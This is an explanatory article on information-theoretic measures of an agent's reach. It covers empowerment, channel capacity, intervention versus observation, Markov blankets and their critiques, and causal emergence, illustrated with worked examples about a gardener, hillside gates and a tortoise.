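# Measuring how far an agent's influence extends: empowerment, transfer entropy, Markov blankets and the cognitive light cone

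## What reach means, and the information theory needed to measure it

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a robot vacuum cleaner, a person or a piece of software. An agent's reach is how far its influence, predictions or goals extend in space and time. Researchers in robotics, neuroscience and theoretical biology have proposed several measures of reach. One is empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent's actions could alter what it later senses. Another is the cognitive light cone, the biologist Michael Levin's term for the extent in space and time of the largest goals a system can pursue. Empowerment and most related measures use a small part of information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

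### Three questions about one gardener

What an agent could change, what it has changed, and what it is trying to bring about are three different things, though people often treat them as one when they talk about influence. A single case is enough to show the difference.

A gardener has tended the same plot below a reservoir for twenty years, and she holds the key to the reservoir's sluice. She could flood several kilometres of valley tonight. She has changed about two hundred square metres of soil, plus a strip of the neighbouring wood, where a rhododendron she planted has spread without her noticing. She is trying to grow an avenue of oaks that will reach full height a century from now.

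Nobody could work out one of these answers from another. She could cause the flood by using the sluice, but she has never touched it and doesn't want to. She caused the rhododendron in the wood without intending to. She wants the oaks to grow to full size but may be unable to ensure it, since the next owner can fell them. Each answer also requires different evidence. To learn what she could change, an investigator has to know how the valley would respond to actions she has not taken. To learn what she has changed, the investigator has to compare the plot with how it would have been without her. Her goals are easiest to see when something goes wrong, for example in whether she replants after a storm.

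How far ahead an agent can predict is a poor guide to how far its influence extends. The gardener may know the date of an eclipse decades away but cannot change it.

### The loop of acting and sensing

Any calculation needs a model of the agent and its world, and the usual one runs in discrete time steps. At step t the world is in a state s, a description of everything that bears on what happens next. The agent receives an observation o, which may reveal only part of the state, and chooses an action a. The world then moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats:

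s₀ → o₀ → a₀ → s₁ → o₁ → a₁ → s₂ → …

For the gardener, the state might be the soil moisture, the weather and the position of the water valve. The observation is what she can see from the window, and the action is to open or close the valve. A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule for acting that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that cannot see the whole state has to act on its observations instead, often with the help of memory. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, include memory as a separate variable in the loop, because two agents with the same view of the world can act differently if only one of them remembers yesterday.

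A Markov decision process is the standard formal version of this loop. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a. "Markov" refers to the assumption that earlier history does not help predict the next state once the current state and action are known. Textbook versions also attach a reward to each step, but measures of influence do not use it.

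The three questions concern different parts of this model. What the agent could change depends on the kernel and the starting state, while what it has changed also depends on the policy it followed. None of these specifies what the agent is trying to bring about, so the modeller has to add that goal, for instance as the set of states that satisfy it. Some goals, such as never letting the pond run dry, constrain a whole path. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) represent such a goal as a set of trajectories. They point out that it can still be represented as a set of states if each state also records the history that led to it.

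Their model has a human and a robot who act at the same time. Averaging the kernel over the robot's policy gives the human's influence, so an agent's influence can depend on what other agents do. For example, if a neighbour resets the gardener's valve on some nights, the gardener's influence over the water falls, even though the valve works as well as before.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

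Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has entropy H = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has zero entropy. With n equally likely outcomes, the formula reduces to log₂ n, so eight outcomes give 3 bits.

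Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once X is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing X makes:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Suppose a switch in the gardener's shed controls a lamp perfectly, and she leaves the switch up on half of all evenings. The lamp's state has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to 0 once the switch's position is known, so the mutual information between them is I = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that the lamp's state provides as much information about the switch's position as the reverse, so it cannot show on its own which one controls the other.

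Conditional mutual information asks the same thing with a further variable Z already known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z).

Conditional mutual information can be larger than plain mutual information. Suppose there is a second switch in the house, wired as on a staircase so that the lamp is lit when the two switches differ, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The shed switch alone then gives no information about the lamp, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Once the position of the house switch is known, the shed switch determines whether the lamp is lit, so the conditional mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

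Mutual information depends on how often each input occurs. If the gardener goes back to the perfect single switch but turns it up only one evening in ten, the lamp's entropy drops to 0.469 bits and the mutual information drops with it, although the wiring has not changed. Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit by taking the largest value over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y).

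For the perfect switch, C is 1 bit however the gardener uses it. Capacity depends only on the switch and the lamp, while mutual information also depends on her habits. Taking the maximum over all the ways she could use the switch accounts for much of the difference between measuring what an agent could do and measuring what it does.

Now let the switch fail one time in ten, in the sense that the lamp ends up in the wrong state. The best input is an even mix of up and down, and

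C = 1 − (0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂ (1/0.9)) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay introduces the same channel with the example of a disk drive that flips a tenth of the bits written to it.

The figure here is lower than the 0.9 many people expect, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Shannon illustrated this with a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. Subtracting the errors would give 990 bits per second, but allowing for the receiver's uncertainty lowers the rate to 919. In his extreme case, the noise is so heavy that the output is unrelated to the input. Half the digits still arrive correct by chance, so subtracting errors would give 500 bits per second even though the line conveys no information.

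A fraction of a bit has a definite meaning only over many uses of a channel. MacKay shows that sending each digit three times and taking a majority vote cuts his disk drive's error rate from 10% to about 3%, at a third of the speed, and that reaching an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ takes about sixty repetitions. Shannon proved that other codes do far better, and that at any transmission rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as one likes. A thousand flicks of the faulty switch could therefore carry somewhat fewer than 531 reliable yes-or-no choices. An agent that acts only once gets no such benefit. If the gardener flicks the switch once, her choice has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, and 0.531 bits describes her situation only loosely.

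### Why watching is different from intervening

All of these quantities can be computed from a table of how often things occur together, but such a table can be badly misleading about influence. Suppose half of all summer days are hot, and the gardener's tomatoes droop on every hot day and on no cool one. She wears a hat on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool days. The mutual information between hat and drooping is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the same as for the faulty switch, even though her hat has no effect on the tomatoes.

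An experiment exposes this. If a coin toss decides each morning whether she wears the hat, the plants droop on half the days with it and half the days without it, so the mutual information between hat and drooping is zero. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish how much knowing the state of a source helps predict a destination from how much changing the source would alter the destination. Measuring the second requires an intervention, or knowledge that can stand in for one.

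Sometimes existing records can stand in. If the weather is the only common cause, an analyst can work out how the plants would fare with the hat on each kind of day, then weight the results by how often each kind of day occurs:

p(droop | hat imposed) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The answer for a bare head is also ½, so the hat has no effect. This calculation, called the back-door adjustment, works only if every combination of hat and heat occurs in the records, as Lizier and Prokopenko note. It works here because the gardener sometimes broke her habit. If she had worn the hat on every hot day and never on a cool one, even a very long diary could not separate the effect of the hat from that of the heat.

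Observation can also miss influence. If she waters so well that the soil is always moist, the soil's entropy is zero, so its mutual information with her watering is zero too, even though the bed would dry out within days if she stopped. Skilled control can therefore look like no influence to someone working from logs. Lizier and Prokopenko found a similar effect in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule based on their own state and their neighbours'. Where the pattern repeats regularly, a cell's own past already predicts its next state, so watching the neighbour adds almost nothing, but imposing a different state on the neighbour would still have changed the cell.

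For this reason, Salge and colleagues define the agent's channel by what follows when someone sets the action from outside. They allow observational data instead if the investigator can rule out both a common cause and any influence of the outcome on the action.

### What a number of bits leaves out

Bits measure how many outcomes can be distinguished, regardless of how much those outcomes matter. Salge and colleagues show that in a deterministic world, the capacity from actions to later sensations is the logarithm of the number of different sensations the agent can bring about. If the gardener can put a flowerpot in any of eight places on a shelf, that is 3 bits. Choosing whether to open the sluice is only 1 bit, even though it determines whether the valley floods. Shannon left the meaning of messages out of his theory as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", which was right for telephone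 lines.

The count also doesn't depend on whether the outcome is the wanted one. A switch wired backwards, so that "up" always turns the lamp off, has a capacity of 1 bit like any other perfect switch. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that if someone rewires a system so that pursuing each goal leads to the outcome of a different one, the mutual information between goals and outcomes stays the same while the chance of attaining any goal falls to zero.

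The formula doesn't include distance or duration, so we have to add them by choosing where and when to measure the outcome. Suppose water runs down a hillside through a line of gates, and each gate takes the position of the one above it nine times in ten and the opposite position otherwise. The gardener sets the handle at the top. Her capacity to influence the first gate is 0.531 bits. For the second it is 0.320, for the third 0.198 and for the tenth about 0.008. It never reaches exactly zero, so her reach has no end unless we set a cut-off. Her reach is four gates with a cut-off of 0.1 bits and nine with a cut-off of 0.01 bits, and information theory gives no reason to prefer either cut-off.

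### The order of work

Measuring reach therefore begins with decisions, and their order matters because each one changes what the next applies to. The first is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its world. If the timer on the garden hose counts as part of the gardener, its switching is one of her actions; if it counts as part of the garden, its switching is part of how the world responds to her. The second is the level of description. Soil recorded only as wet or dry can yield at most 1 bit, while a scale of a hundred moisture readings allows up to 6.6 bits. The third is the horizon, or how many steps ahead to look, which can reverse a comparison. Watering the garden in the morning has a visible effect by evening but none after a month of rain, whereas planting an acorn makes no visible difference for a year but a large one after fifty.

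The last element is the estimator, the procedure that turns data into a figure. The investigator can calculate the answer directly if the kernel is known and small, but if there are only records, chance coincidences inflate the estimate. For example, two unrelated yes-or-no variables recorded once a day for twenty days show an average mutual information of roughly 0.04 bits, although their true mutual information is zero.

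Only then can the investigator say what the figure measures. If 0.531 bits is the maximum over all the ways the gardener might set the faulty switch, it measures the influence she could have on the lamp. If it comes from the settings she chose, and nothing else was driving both her and the lamp, it measures the influence she has exercised. The hat produced the same value without any influence. None of the three calculations involves the oaks.

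## Drawing the agent's boundary with Markov blankets

We can count the timer on a garden hose as part of the gardener or part of the garden, whichever is more convenient. But people disagree about where a cell, an ant colony or a flame ends, and an investigator would rather find that boundary in the data than choose it. The best-known method uses the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside statistically independent of what is outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea to simplify calculations about networks of variables, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later used it to describe what separates a living thing from its surroundings.

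### Pearl's definition

Pearl drew a network as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. A variable's parents are those with arrows pointing to it, and its children are those its own arrows point to. Its Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given the blanket,

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket),

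so the conditional mutual information between inside and outside is zero bits.

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a graph of seven nodes. Node 5's parents are nodes 2 and 3, its children are nodes 6 and 7, and node 4 is another parent of its children. The blanket of node 5 is therefore {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}. Node 1 is the only remaining node, and its state gives no further information about node 5 once the states of the blanket nodes are known.

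The blanket includes the children's other parents, even though they need not influence the variable or be influenced by it. In the staircase lamp example, the position of the house switch alone gives no information about the shed switch, but anyone who can also see the lamp can work out one from the other. If the shed switch's blanket contained only the lamp, the house switch would still give information about the shed switch from outside the blanket, so the blanket has to contain both.

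### Five gates, six possible agents

Five neighbouring gates on the hillside, labelled A to E from the top down, are each open half the time, and each is an imperfect copy of the one above. Gate C has B as its parent and D as its only child, and D has no other parent, so {B, D} is a blanket of C. Gate A's position gives 0.320 bits of information about C's, but it adds nothing once B's position is known, because A can affect C only through B.

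Now treat B, C and D as a single unit. Its blanket is {A, E}, because once A and E are known, gates further up or down the hill give no more information about the unit. This hill has only five gates, so there are none beyond A and E, but adding one at each end would give the blanket something to separate the unit from. Other stretches work the same way. B alone has the blanket {A, C}, and B and C together have {A, D}. A line of five gates contains six unbroken stretches with a gate on either side, and a line of 128 contains 8,001.

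All of them satisfy the definition exactly, so the definition doesn't determine whether the agent is C or {B, C, D}, which is three times as large.

### Friston's four kinds of state

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, divided the blanket itself in two, which turned Pearl's definition into something that resembles the loop of sensing and acting. Sensory states carry influence inwards and active states carry it outwards. He stated the division as a restriction on which variables can directly change which:

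| States | What can directly change them | In a cell |
|---|---|---|
| External | external, sensory and active states | the surroundings |
| Sensory | external, sensory and active states | the surface membrane |
| Active | sensory, active and internal states | filaments of the cell's skeleton |
| Internal | sensory, active and internal states | the cell's interior |

Internal and external states never change each other directly. Friston argued that such boundaries are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances, because if two regions are too far apart to affect each other, whatever lies between them forms a blanket. His much larger claim, the free energy principle, is that if a system with such a boundary persists, its internal states will appear to infer the outside causes of its sensations.

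### From couplings to a blanket

Friston tested the idea on a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 small subsystems. Each had a position and three fluctuating electrochemical states, which influenced only neighbours within a fixed distance. He looked for a blanket as follows:

1. Record the couplings in a matrix A, with a 1 in row j and column i if subsystem i can influence subsystem j. Friston counted every pair that came within range during the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run.
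2. Compute B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The three terms pick out children, parents and parents of children.
3. Find the principal eigenvector of B, which gives each subsystem a score for how strongly it belongs to the most interconnected cluster.
4. Label the k subsystems with the highest scores internal. Friston used k = 8.
5. Label everything else that B links to them as blanket. The parts of it that external states influence are sensory, and the rest are active.

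In the soup, this left 82 external subsystems and so 38 in the blanket. Friston then stopped the internal, sensory or active subsystems from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states. The cluster kept its shape without these interventions but broke up under each of them. The procedure had therefore picked out parts that mattered to the cluster's survival, though the test does not show that eight was the right number of internal subsystems.

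Even with the same couplings, changing that number, k, changes which of the five gates make up the agent. Scaled so that the largest is 1, the gates' scores from A to E are 0.55, 0.92, 1, 0.76 and 0.28. With k = 1, the procedure returns C as the interior and {B, D} as its blanket. With k = 2, the interior is {B, C} and the blanket is {A, D}. With k = 3, the interior is {B, C, D} and the blanket is {A, E}.

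Friston acknowledged that a system can have many blankets. He conjectured that living things are the systems whose blankets have the lowest entropy, meaning that the boundary changes little while everything around it changes a lot. But he added that low entropy is not enough to identify living things, since a petrified stone has low entropy too.

### Boundaries that move

Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame cannot possess a Markov blanket, because gas molecules leave its surface almost at once and destroy any pattern of interactions. That would be a serious gap in a theory of living things, which also replace their matter, only more slowly. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, argue that the problem comes from attaching the blanket to particular pieces of matter. Their algorithm labels each small element as object, boundary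 or environment. The label can change from moment to moment, but an element must become boundary before it can pass from object to environment. The algorithm searches for labels under which a few summary variables, one group for each label, account for the motion of all the elements. Because there are far too many possible blankets to check, Beck and Ramstead ran each search at least ten times from different starting points and kept the result with the best score on a statistical measure that favours simple descriptions.

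Beck and Ramstead tried their algorithm on four simulated systems. One was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging steel ball strikes a row of others and knocks one out at the far end. An older method based on forces, which assigns fixed labels, found a single object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm usually labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that existed only around the moment of collision. Its next most common result labelled the still balls as the boundary, the moving balls on one side as the object and those on the other side as the environment. Beck and Ramstead point out that people see the toy in both ways, but this means the algorithm can place the object differently for the same motion.

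On a burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as the object, with boundaries at the front and back of the burning zone, and stopped labelling an object when the flame went out. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but they scored worse. In a simulated cell-like cluster of particles, Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and the algorithm used five, including the nucleus and the membrane at different stages of formation. They also tried the Lorenz attractor, in which a single point follows a chaotic path around two lobes. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in one lobe, "environment" in the other and "boundary" on the way across, so the boundary marked a change in behaviour and did not enclose a region of space.

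These demonstrations use simulated data, and Beck and Ramstead say that this version cannot be relied on for prediction, partly because it treats all the underlying motion as linear. The flame result answers the old objection that a thing whose matter changes cannot have a blanket. But allowing blankets to move greatly increases the number of candidates, and the definition of a blanket doesn't determine which to choose, so Beck and Ramstead had to add parsimony as a criterion.

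### Blankets within blankets

Another response to having many blankets is to accept them all. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe a living thing as a set of nested Markov blankets. Cells have their own, organs made of cells have larger ones, and the organism has one that encloses them all. Each level is a whole made of smaller parts and is also part of something larger. On this view, the {B, D} and {A, E} blankets are compatible, since C can be a part of the whole {B, C, D}.

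Kirchhoff and colleagues also hold that an agent's outermost boundary need not be its skin. The water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater, traps air bubbles in the fine hairs on its abdomen, and the bubbles refill with oxygen from the water. The insect could not stay underwater for long without them, so Kirchhoff and colleagues count them as part of its blanket. By this measure, an agent would extend as far as its outermost blanket, which for the water boatman includes the bubbles.

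The outermost blanket is difficult to identify. Kirchhoff and colleagues place organisms inside social groups and ecosystems, which they say also have blankets. If the outermost blanket sets the size of the agent, a water boatman would be as large as its pond. Drawing the boundary at the insect's bubbles requires a reason beyond the nesting, such as that the insect collects and carries them. The 2018 paper also doesn't show that nested blankets form by themselves, and refers to separate simulations for that.

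Having a Markov blanket does not make something an agent. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step, and Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as a blanket between them. They do not call the clocks autonomous, because they require an autonomous system to be able to weigh the future consequences of its actions. Their test of agency therefore concerns what happens inside the boundary.

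### A tool or a real edge

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argue that writers on the free energy principle have used the term "Markov blanket" for two things. They distinguish a Pearl blanket, which is a feature of a model used to work out which variables an inference needs, from a Friston blanket, which is supposed to be a physical boundary that a system has whether or not anyone models it. They argue that the mathematics supports only the modelling tool, and that treating it as a boundary in the world takes further philosophical assumptions. Such critics are often called instrumentalists because they regard the blanket as the investigator's instrument.

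For example, if nobody recorded gate B, the graph would run straight from A to C, and C's blanket would be {A, D}. The boundary would move because the notebook had one fewer column, even though nothing on the hillside had changed.

Some of the literature they criticise does make strong claims. *Multiscale integration* calls the blanket an "existential boundary" that sets a thing apart from what it is not. The accepted examples also vary widely. *Answering Schrödinger's question* includes both the surface of a cell and "carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web". The words "carefully chosen" suggest that the boundary depends partly on the modeller's choice, as the instrumentalists argue.

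Other critics accept the project but dispute its mathematics. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions of the blanket in Friston's work. In 2013 he defined it by couplings, requiring that the inside and the outside never change each other directly. Later papers, such as *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, define it by statistics, requiring that the inside and the outside be independent once the state of the blanket is known. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other.

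The two definitions can disagree. For example, rain might soak through a shed wall, leaving a puddle outside and a damp floor inside, and the wall might dry by the next day. The rain reaches the floor only through the wall, so the coupling definition holds. But someone who knows only that the wall is dry today can still learn about the floor by looking at the puddle.

Biehl and colleagues give an example with four variables, one of each of Friston's kinds, in which the internal and external variables are not directly coupled. Their figures imply that these two variables still have a dependence of about 0.017 bits once the sensory and active states are known. An investigator who needs a workable boundary for measuring influence could often tolerate a dependence that small, but Friston's 2013 argument requires it to be zero, because it treats the flow of influence and the long-run statistics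 as having the same blanket. Biehl and colleagues also found a counterexample to the argument's central lemma, though they say the general ideas behind it may still be worth pursuing.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested the statistical condition in the simplest systems that could qualify, with weak linear couplings and random noise. The condition held only for a very narrow range of parameters. The systems that met all the theory's requirements also lacked the asymmetry between perceiving and acting that is normal in living things. Aguilera and colleagues expect more complicated systems to do no better, since stronger and nonlinear interactions mix the inside and the outside further.

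Friston's collaborators conceded part of this critique. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) say the critique helped clarify the principle's scope, but they dispute its treatment of free energy. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) grants that many of the derivations he discusses are correct and that the usual formulation is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that the principle can be recovered by describing whole paths through time instead of momentary states.

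Beck and Ramstead take up that proposal. In the shed, the path version means knowing how damp the wall was at every moment. That record includes yesterday's soaking, so the puddle adds no information about the floor. This works in general only if no single blanket variable takes direct input from both sides. Otherwise, the staircase-lamp problem returns. Friston's split into sensory and active states meets that requirement.

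The path version is a good reply to the objection that coupling and statistical dependence don't always match, but it requires the blanket's whole history. It doesn't help us choose between C and {B, C, D}, because both have blankets in either version. On that question, Beck and Ramstead are close to the instrumentalists. They write that their labels are useful for prediction and data compression, and disclaim any "metaphysical significance" for the labelled objects.

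### Individuals as carriers of information

In *The information theory of individuality* (2020), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues identify individuals by their persistence in time rather than by a surface. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. If S is the state of a candidate individual today, S′ its state tomorrow and E the state of its environment today, the basic quantity is I(S; S′), the number of bits of information that S gives about S′. They also consider I(S; S′ | E), the information that S adds about S′ once E is known.

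Three greenhouse vents show how these differ. Suppose each vent is open half the time, and a random half of all days are hot.

- A rusty vent stays as it is nine days in ten, whatever the weather. Its past gives 0.531 bits about tomorrow, and the weather adds nothing.
- A vent on a heat-sensitive spring is open tomorrow if today is hot and shut if it is not. Its own past gives 0 bits, and the weather gives 1.
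- A vent with a ratchet changes position after a hot day and stays put after a cool one. Its past alone gives 0 bits, but its past gives 1 bit to someone who knows the weather.

Krakauer and colleagues would describe these patterns as different forms of individuality. In the organismal form, the system's own past is informative by itself. In the colonial form, the past is informative when combined with the environment, as with the ratchet. The sprung vent is close to their driven form, in which the environment supplies most of the information.

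This approach suits cases that blankets handle awkwardly, such as a flame, whose pattern persists while its molecules are replaced, or a colony, whose members can be scattered with no membrane around them. It also measures individuality by degree, whereas the blanket definition gives only a yes or no. However, the rusty vent has the highest plain score of the three, and an undisturbed stone could score even higher, so carrying information forward is not enough for agency. The score also never falls when variables are added to the candidate, so maximising it alone would always select the whole garden. A penalty for size is needed to prevent this, much as parsimony does for Beck and Ramstead.

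### Why the edge of the body is not the edge of its influence

Suppose gate C is the agent and {B, D} is its blanket. C can still affect gates beyond the blanket. Those gates are independent of C once the blanket is known, but this means only that C's influence on them travels through D. Someone who sets C can still convey 0.320 bits to E. With a cut-off of 0.1 bits, C's influence extends four gates down a long enough hill, three of them beyond its blanket.

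The gardener's skin is likewise about half a metre across, while the flood she could release would run for kilometres. Her blanket gives the size of her body and includes the hand that turns the sluice, but it holds no information about how much water is behind the sluice.

Friston also used the activity of the internal subsystems in his soup to predict the movements of the external ones. The subsystem he could predict best was the one furthest from the internal subsystems, at the edge of the soup and far beyond the blanket. He notes that such a match leaves open whether the inside is registering the outside or causing it.

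The choice of boundary still changes any later measurement of influence. The agent's capacity to influence gate E is 0.320 bits if the agent is C, and 0.531 bits if the agent is {B, C, D} and can set D directly, even though every gate on the hill works the same way in both cases.

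## Choosing the level of description with effective information

After deciding what belongs to the agent, an investigator must still choose how finely to describe it. An animal can be described as molecules, as cells or as a single organism. Each description has its own states and its own rules for moving between them, so measured influence can differ from one to the next. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, compared levels by their effective information, which is the mutual information between a system's state and its next state when someone sets the first state at random. They found that a coarse description can have more effective information than a fine one, even when the fine description completely determines the coarse one.

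### One tortoise, four places

A tortoise lives in a garden with three flower beds and a walled yard. From any bed, it wanders overnight to one of the three beds with equal probability. If it is in the yard, it stays there.

| Today | Bed 1 tomorrow | Bed 2 tomorrow | Bed 3 tomorrow | Yard tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| Bed 2 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| Bed 3 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
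| Yard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (Hoel, 2017) uses a four-state system with these probabilities. To find its effective information, suppose the gardener draws lots each morning and puts the tortoise in one of the four places, each with probability ¼.

1. Average the four rows. Each bed gets ¼ × (⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) = ¼, and the yard gets ¼ × 1 = ¼. Tomorrow's place therefore has an entropy of 2 bits.
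2. Find the uncertainty that remains once we know where she put the tortoise. It is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits after any bed and 0 after the yard, which averages ¾ × 1.585 = 1.189 bits.
3. Subtract. The effective information is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

We now merge the three beds into one state, "beds". A tortoise stays in whichever of the two states, beds or yard, it starts in. If the gardener chooses between them with equal probability, tomorrow's state has an entropy of 1 bit, and no uncertainty remains once we know her choice. The effective information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits more than before the merge. Hoel and colleagues call such a gain causal emergence.

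Hoel compares merging to an error-correcting code. If someone sent messages by choosing where to place the tortoise, the three beds would be indistinguishable by the next day. Using them as a single signal gives fewer possible messages, but every message arrives intact. The gain can be much larger in a bigger garden. With 999 beds and a yard, the effective information is 0.011 bits, but merging the beds still gives 1 bit.

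### Noise and convergence

A system can lose information in two ways, and the formula separates them. For n states,

determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the rows) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the average row) / log₂ n

effective information = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Determinism is 1 when each state has only one possible successor, and it falls as transitions become noisier. Degeneracy rises when different states lead to the same successor. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) describes degeneracy as the information lost when the system runs backwards.

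The wandering tortoise has a determinism of 1 − 1.189/2 = 0.406 and a degeneracy of 0, so its effective information is 0.406 × 2 = 0.811 bits. Now suppose the gardener puts lettuce in bed 1, and a tortoise in any bed always goes there. Determinism rises to 1, but someone who finds the tortoise by the lettuce cannot tell which bed it came from. The average row is now (¾, 0, 0, ¼), which has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so degeneracy is 1 − 0.811/2 = 0.594 and the effective information is again 0.811 bits. Merging the beds still gives 1 bit, so causal emergence does not require randomness in the system. Hoel's 2016 preprint of *When the map is better than the territory* also describes a deterministic network of six logic gates whose effective information rises from 2.43 to 3 bits under the best grouping.

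### Searching the groupings

The tortoise's beds make an obvious group. In a less familiar system, the investigator has to look for one:

1. Write down the table of transition probabilities at the finest level.
2. List every way of sorting the states into groups.
3. For each grouping, build a smaller table. Average the rows of the states within each group, giving each state equal weight, and add up the probabilities of landing in each group.
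4. Calculate the effective information of each table, setting its groups with equal probability.
5. Keep the grouping with the highest value. If it is coarser than the original description, the difference is the causal emergence.

The tortoise's four places allow 15 groupings. Merging two beds and leaving the third separate gives 0.918 bits, while merging one bed with the yard gives only 0.07. Merging all three beds gives the highest value, 1 bit.

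Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Each added part with two positions doubles the number of states. The five gates on the hillside have 32 joint states, which can be grouped in more than 10²⁶ ways, and a computer checking a billion groupings a second would need about four billion years to check them all. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as clustering the states or training a neural network to propose groupings. Another shortcut estimates the available gain without searching, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into components. None of these methods guarantees finding the best grouping.

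### Protein networks in 1,800 species

Brennan Klein, Hoel and colleagues applied effective information to protein interaction networks. Their data covered more than 1,800 species and more than eight million interactions, according to the review *Emergence* (2025). They compared each network with coarser versions of itself. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports that the coarser versions had less noise and less degeneracy. Causal emergence was generally greater in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones.

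The result fits the idea that larger organisms depend more on organisation above the level of single proteins. But a protein network only lists which proteins interact, and researchers set states at random only in the model built from that list. The comparison is therefore evidence about the structure of the networks. Experiments on living cells would be needed to show whether intervening on groups of proteins has more reliable effects than intervening on single proteins.

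### Where the extra 0.189 bits come from

When the gardener draws lots among four places, she puts the tortoise in the yard on a quarter of mornings. After merging the beds, she puts it there on half of them. If she kept the original odds, choosing the beds three times in four, the merged description would also give 0.811 bits, so merging would gain nothing.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to this change in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, arguing that the probabilities used at the coarse level should follow from those at the fine level. Under that rule, merging states cannot increase mutual information. Channel capacity, which uses the best intervention instead of the uniform one, doesn't increase either. It is 1 bit for the tortoise in both descriptions.

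Hoel argues in defence that a fair test gives every state in a description an equal chance, much as a randomised trial does. He later added that if the coarse probabilities had to follow from the fine ones, someone testing a light switch would have to weight its positions by the number of atoms involved, which no one would do.

This is a good reason to test the merged description with equal probabilities, but it doesn't show that merging creates influence. The gardener could always have sent 1 bit by using the yard half the time. The gain of 0.189 bits is the amount by which the uniform intervention on the fine description falls short of that 1 bit.

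Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, reaches a similar conclusion through a philosophical argument. Anyone who moves the tortoise "to the beds" has to put it in a particular bed, so every coarse intervention is also a fine one. He argues that the coarse description is more informative but adds no causal power. Hoel replies that predicting an event is different from identifying its cause. The positions of all the air molecules in a room would predict a thermostat's reading of 20°C, but many other arrangements would have produced the same reading, so the temperature was necessary for it but that exact arrangement was not. An investigator choosing a level can leave this dispute open, because a more informative description is useful on either view.

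### The 2025 revision

The original measure misses some cases of emergence. For example, suppose a tortoise wanders at random within one of two walled gardens, each with four beds. As before, once we know which garden it is in, knowing its bed doesn't help predict where it will go next. But the effective information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit at the fine level and also 1 bit when each garden becomes a single state, so the measure shows no emergence. The two values match because picking one of the eight beds at random already puts the tortoise in each garden half the time.

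Hoel acknowledged in *Now published*, a post about his revised theory, that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws". His *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) drops the factor log₂ n and scores each description by determinism minus degeneracy. With this formula, merging the beds within each of the two gardens raises the score from 0.33 to 1.

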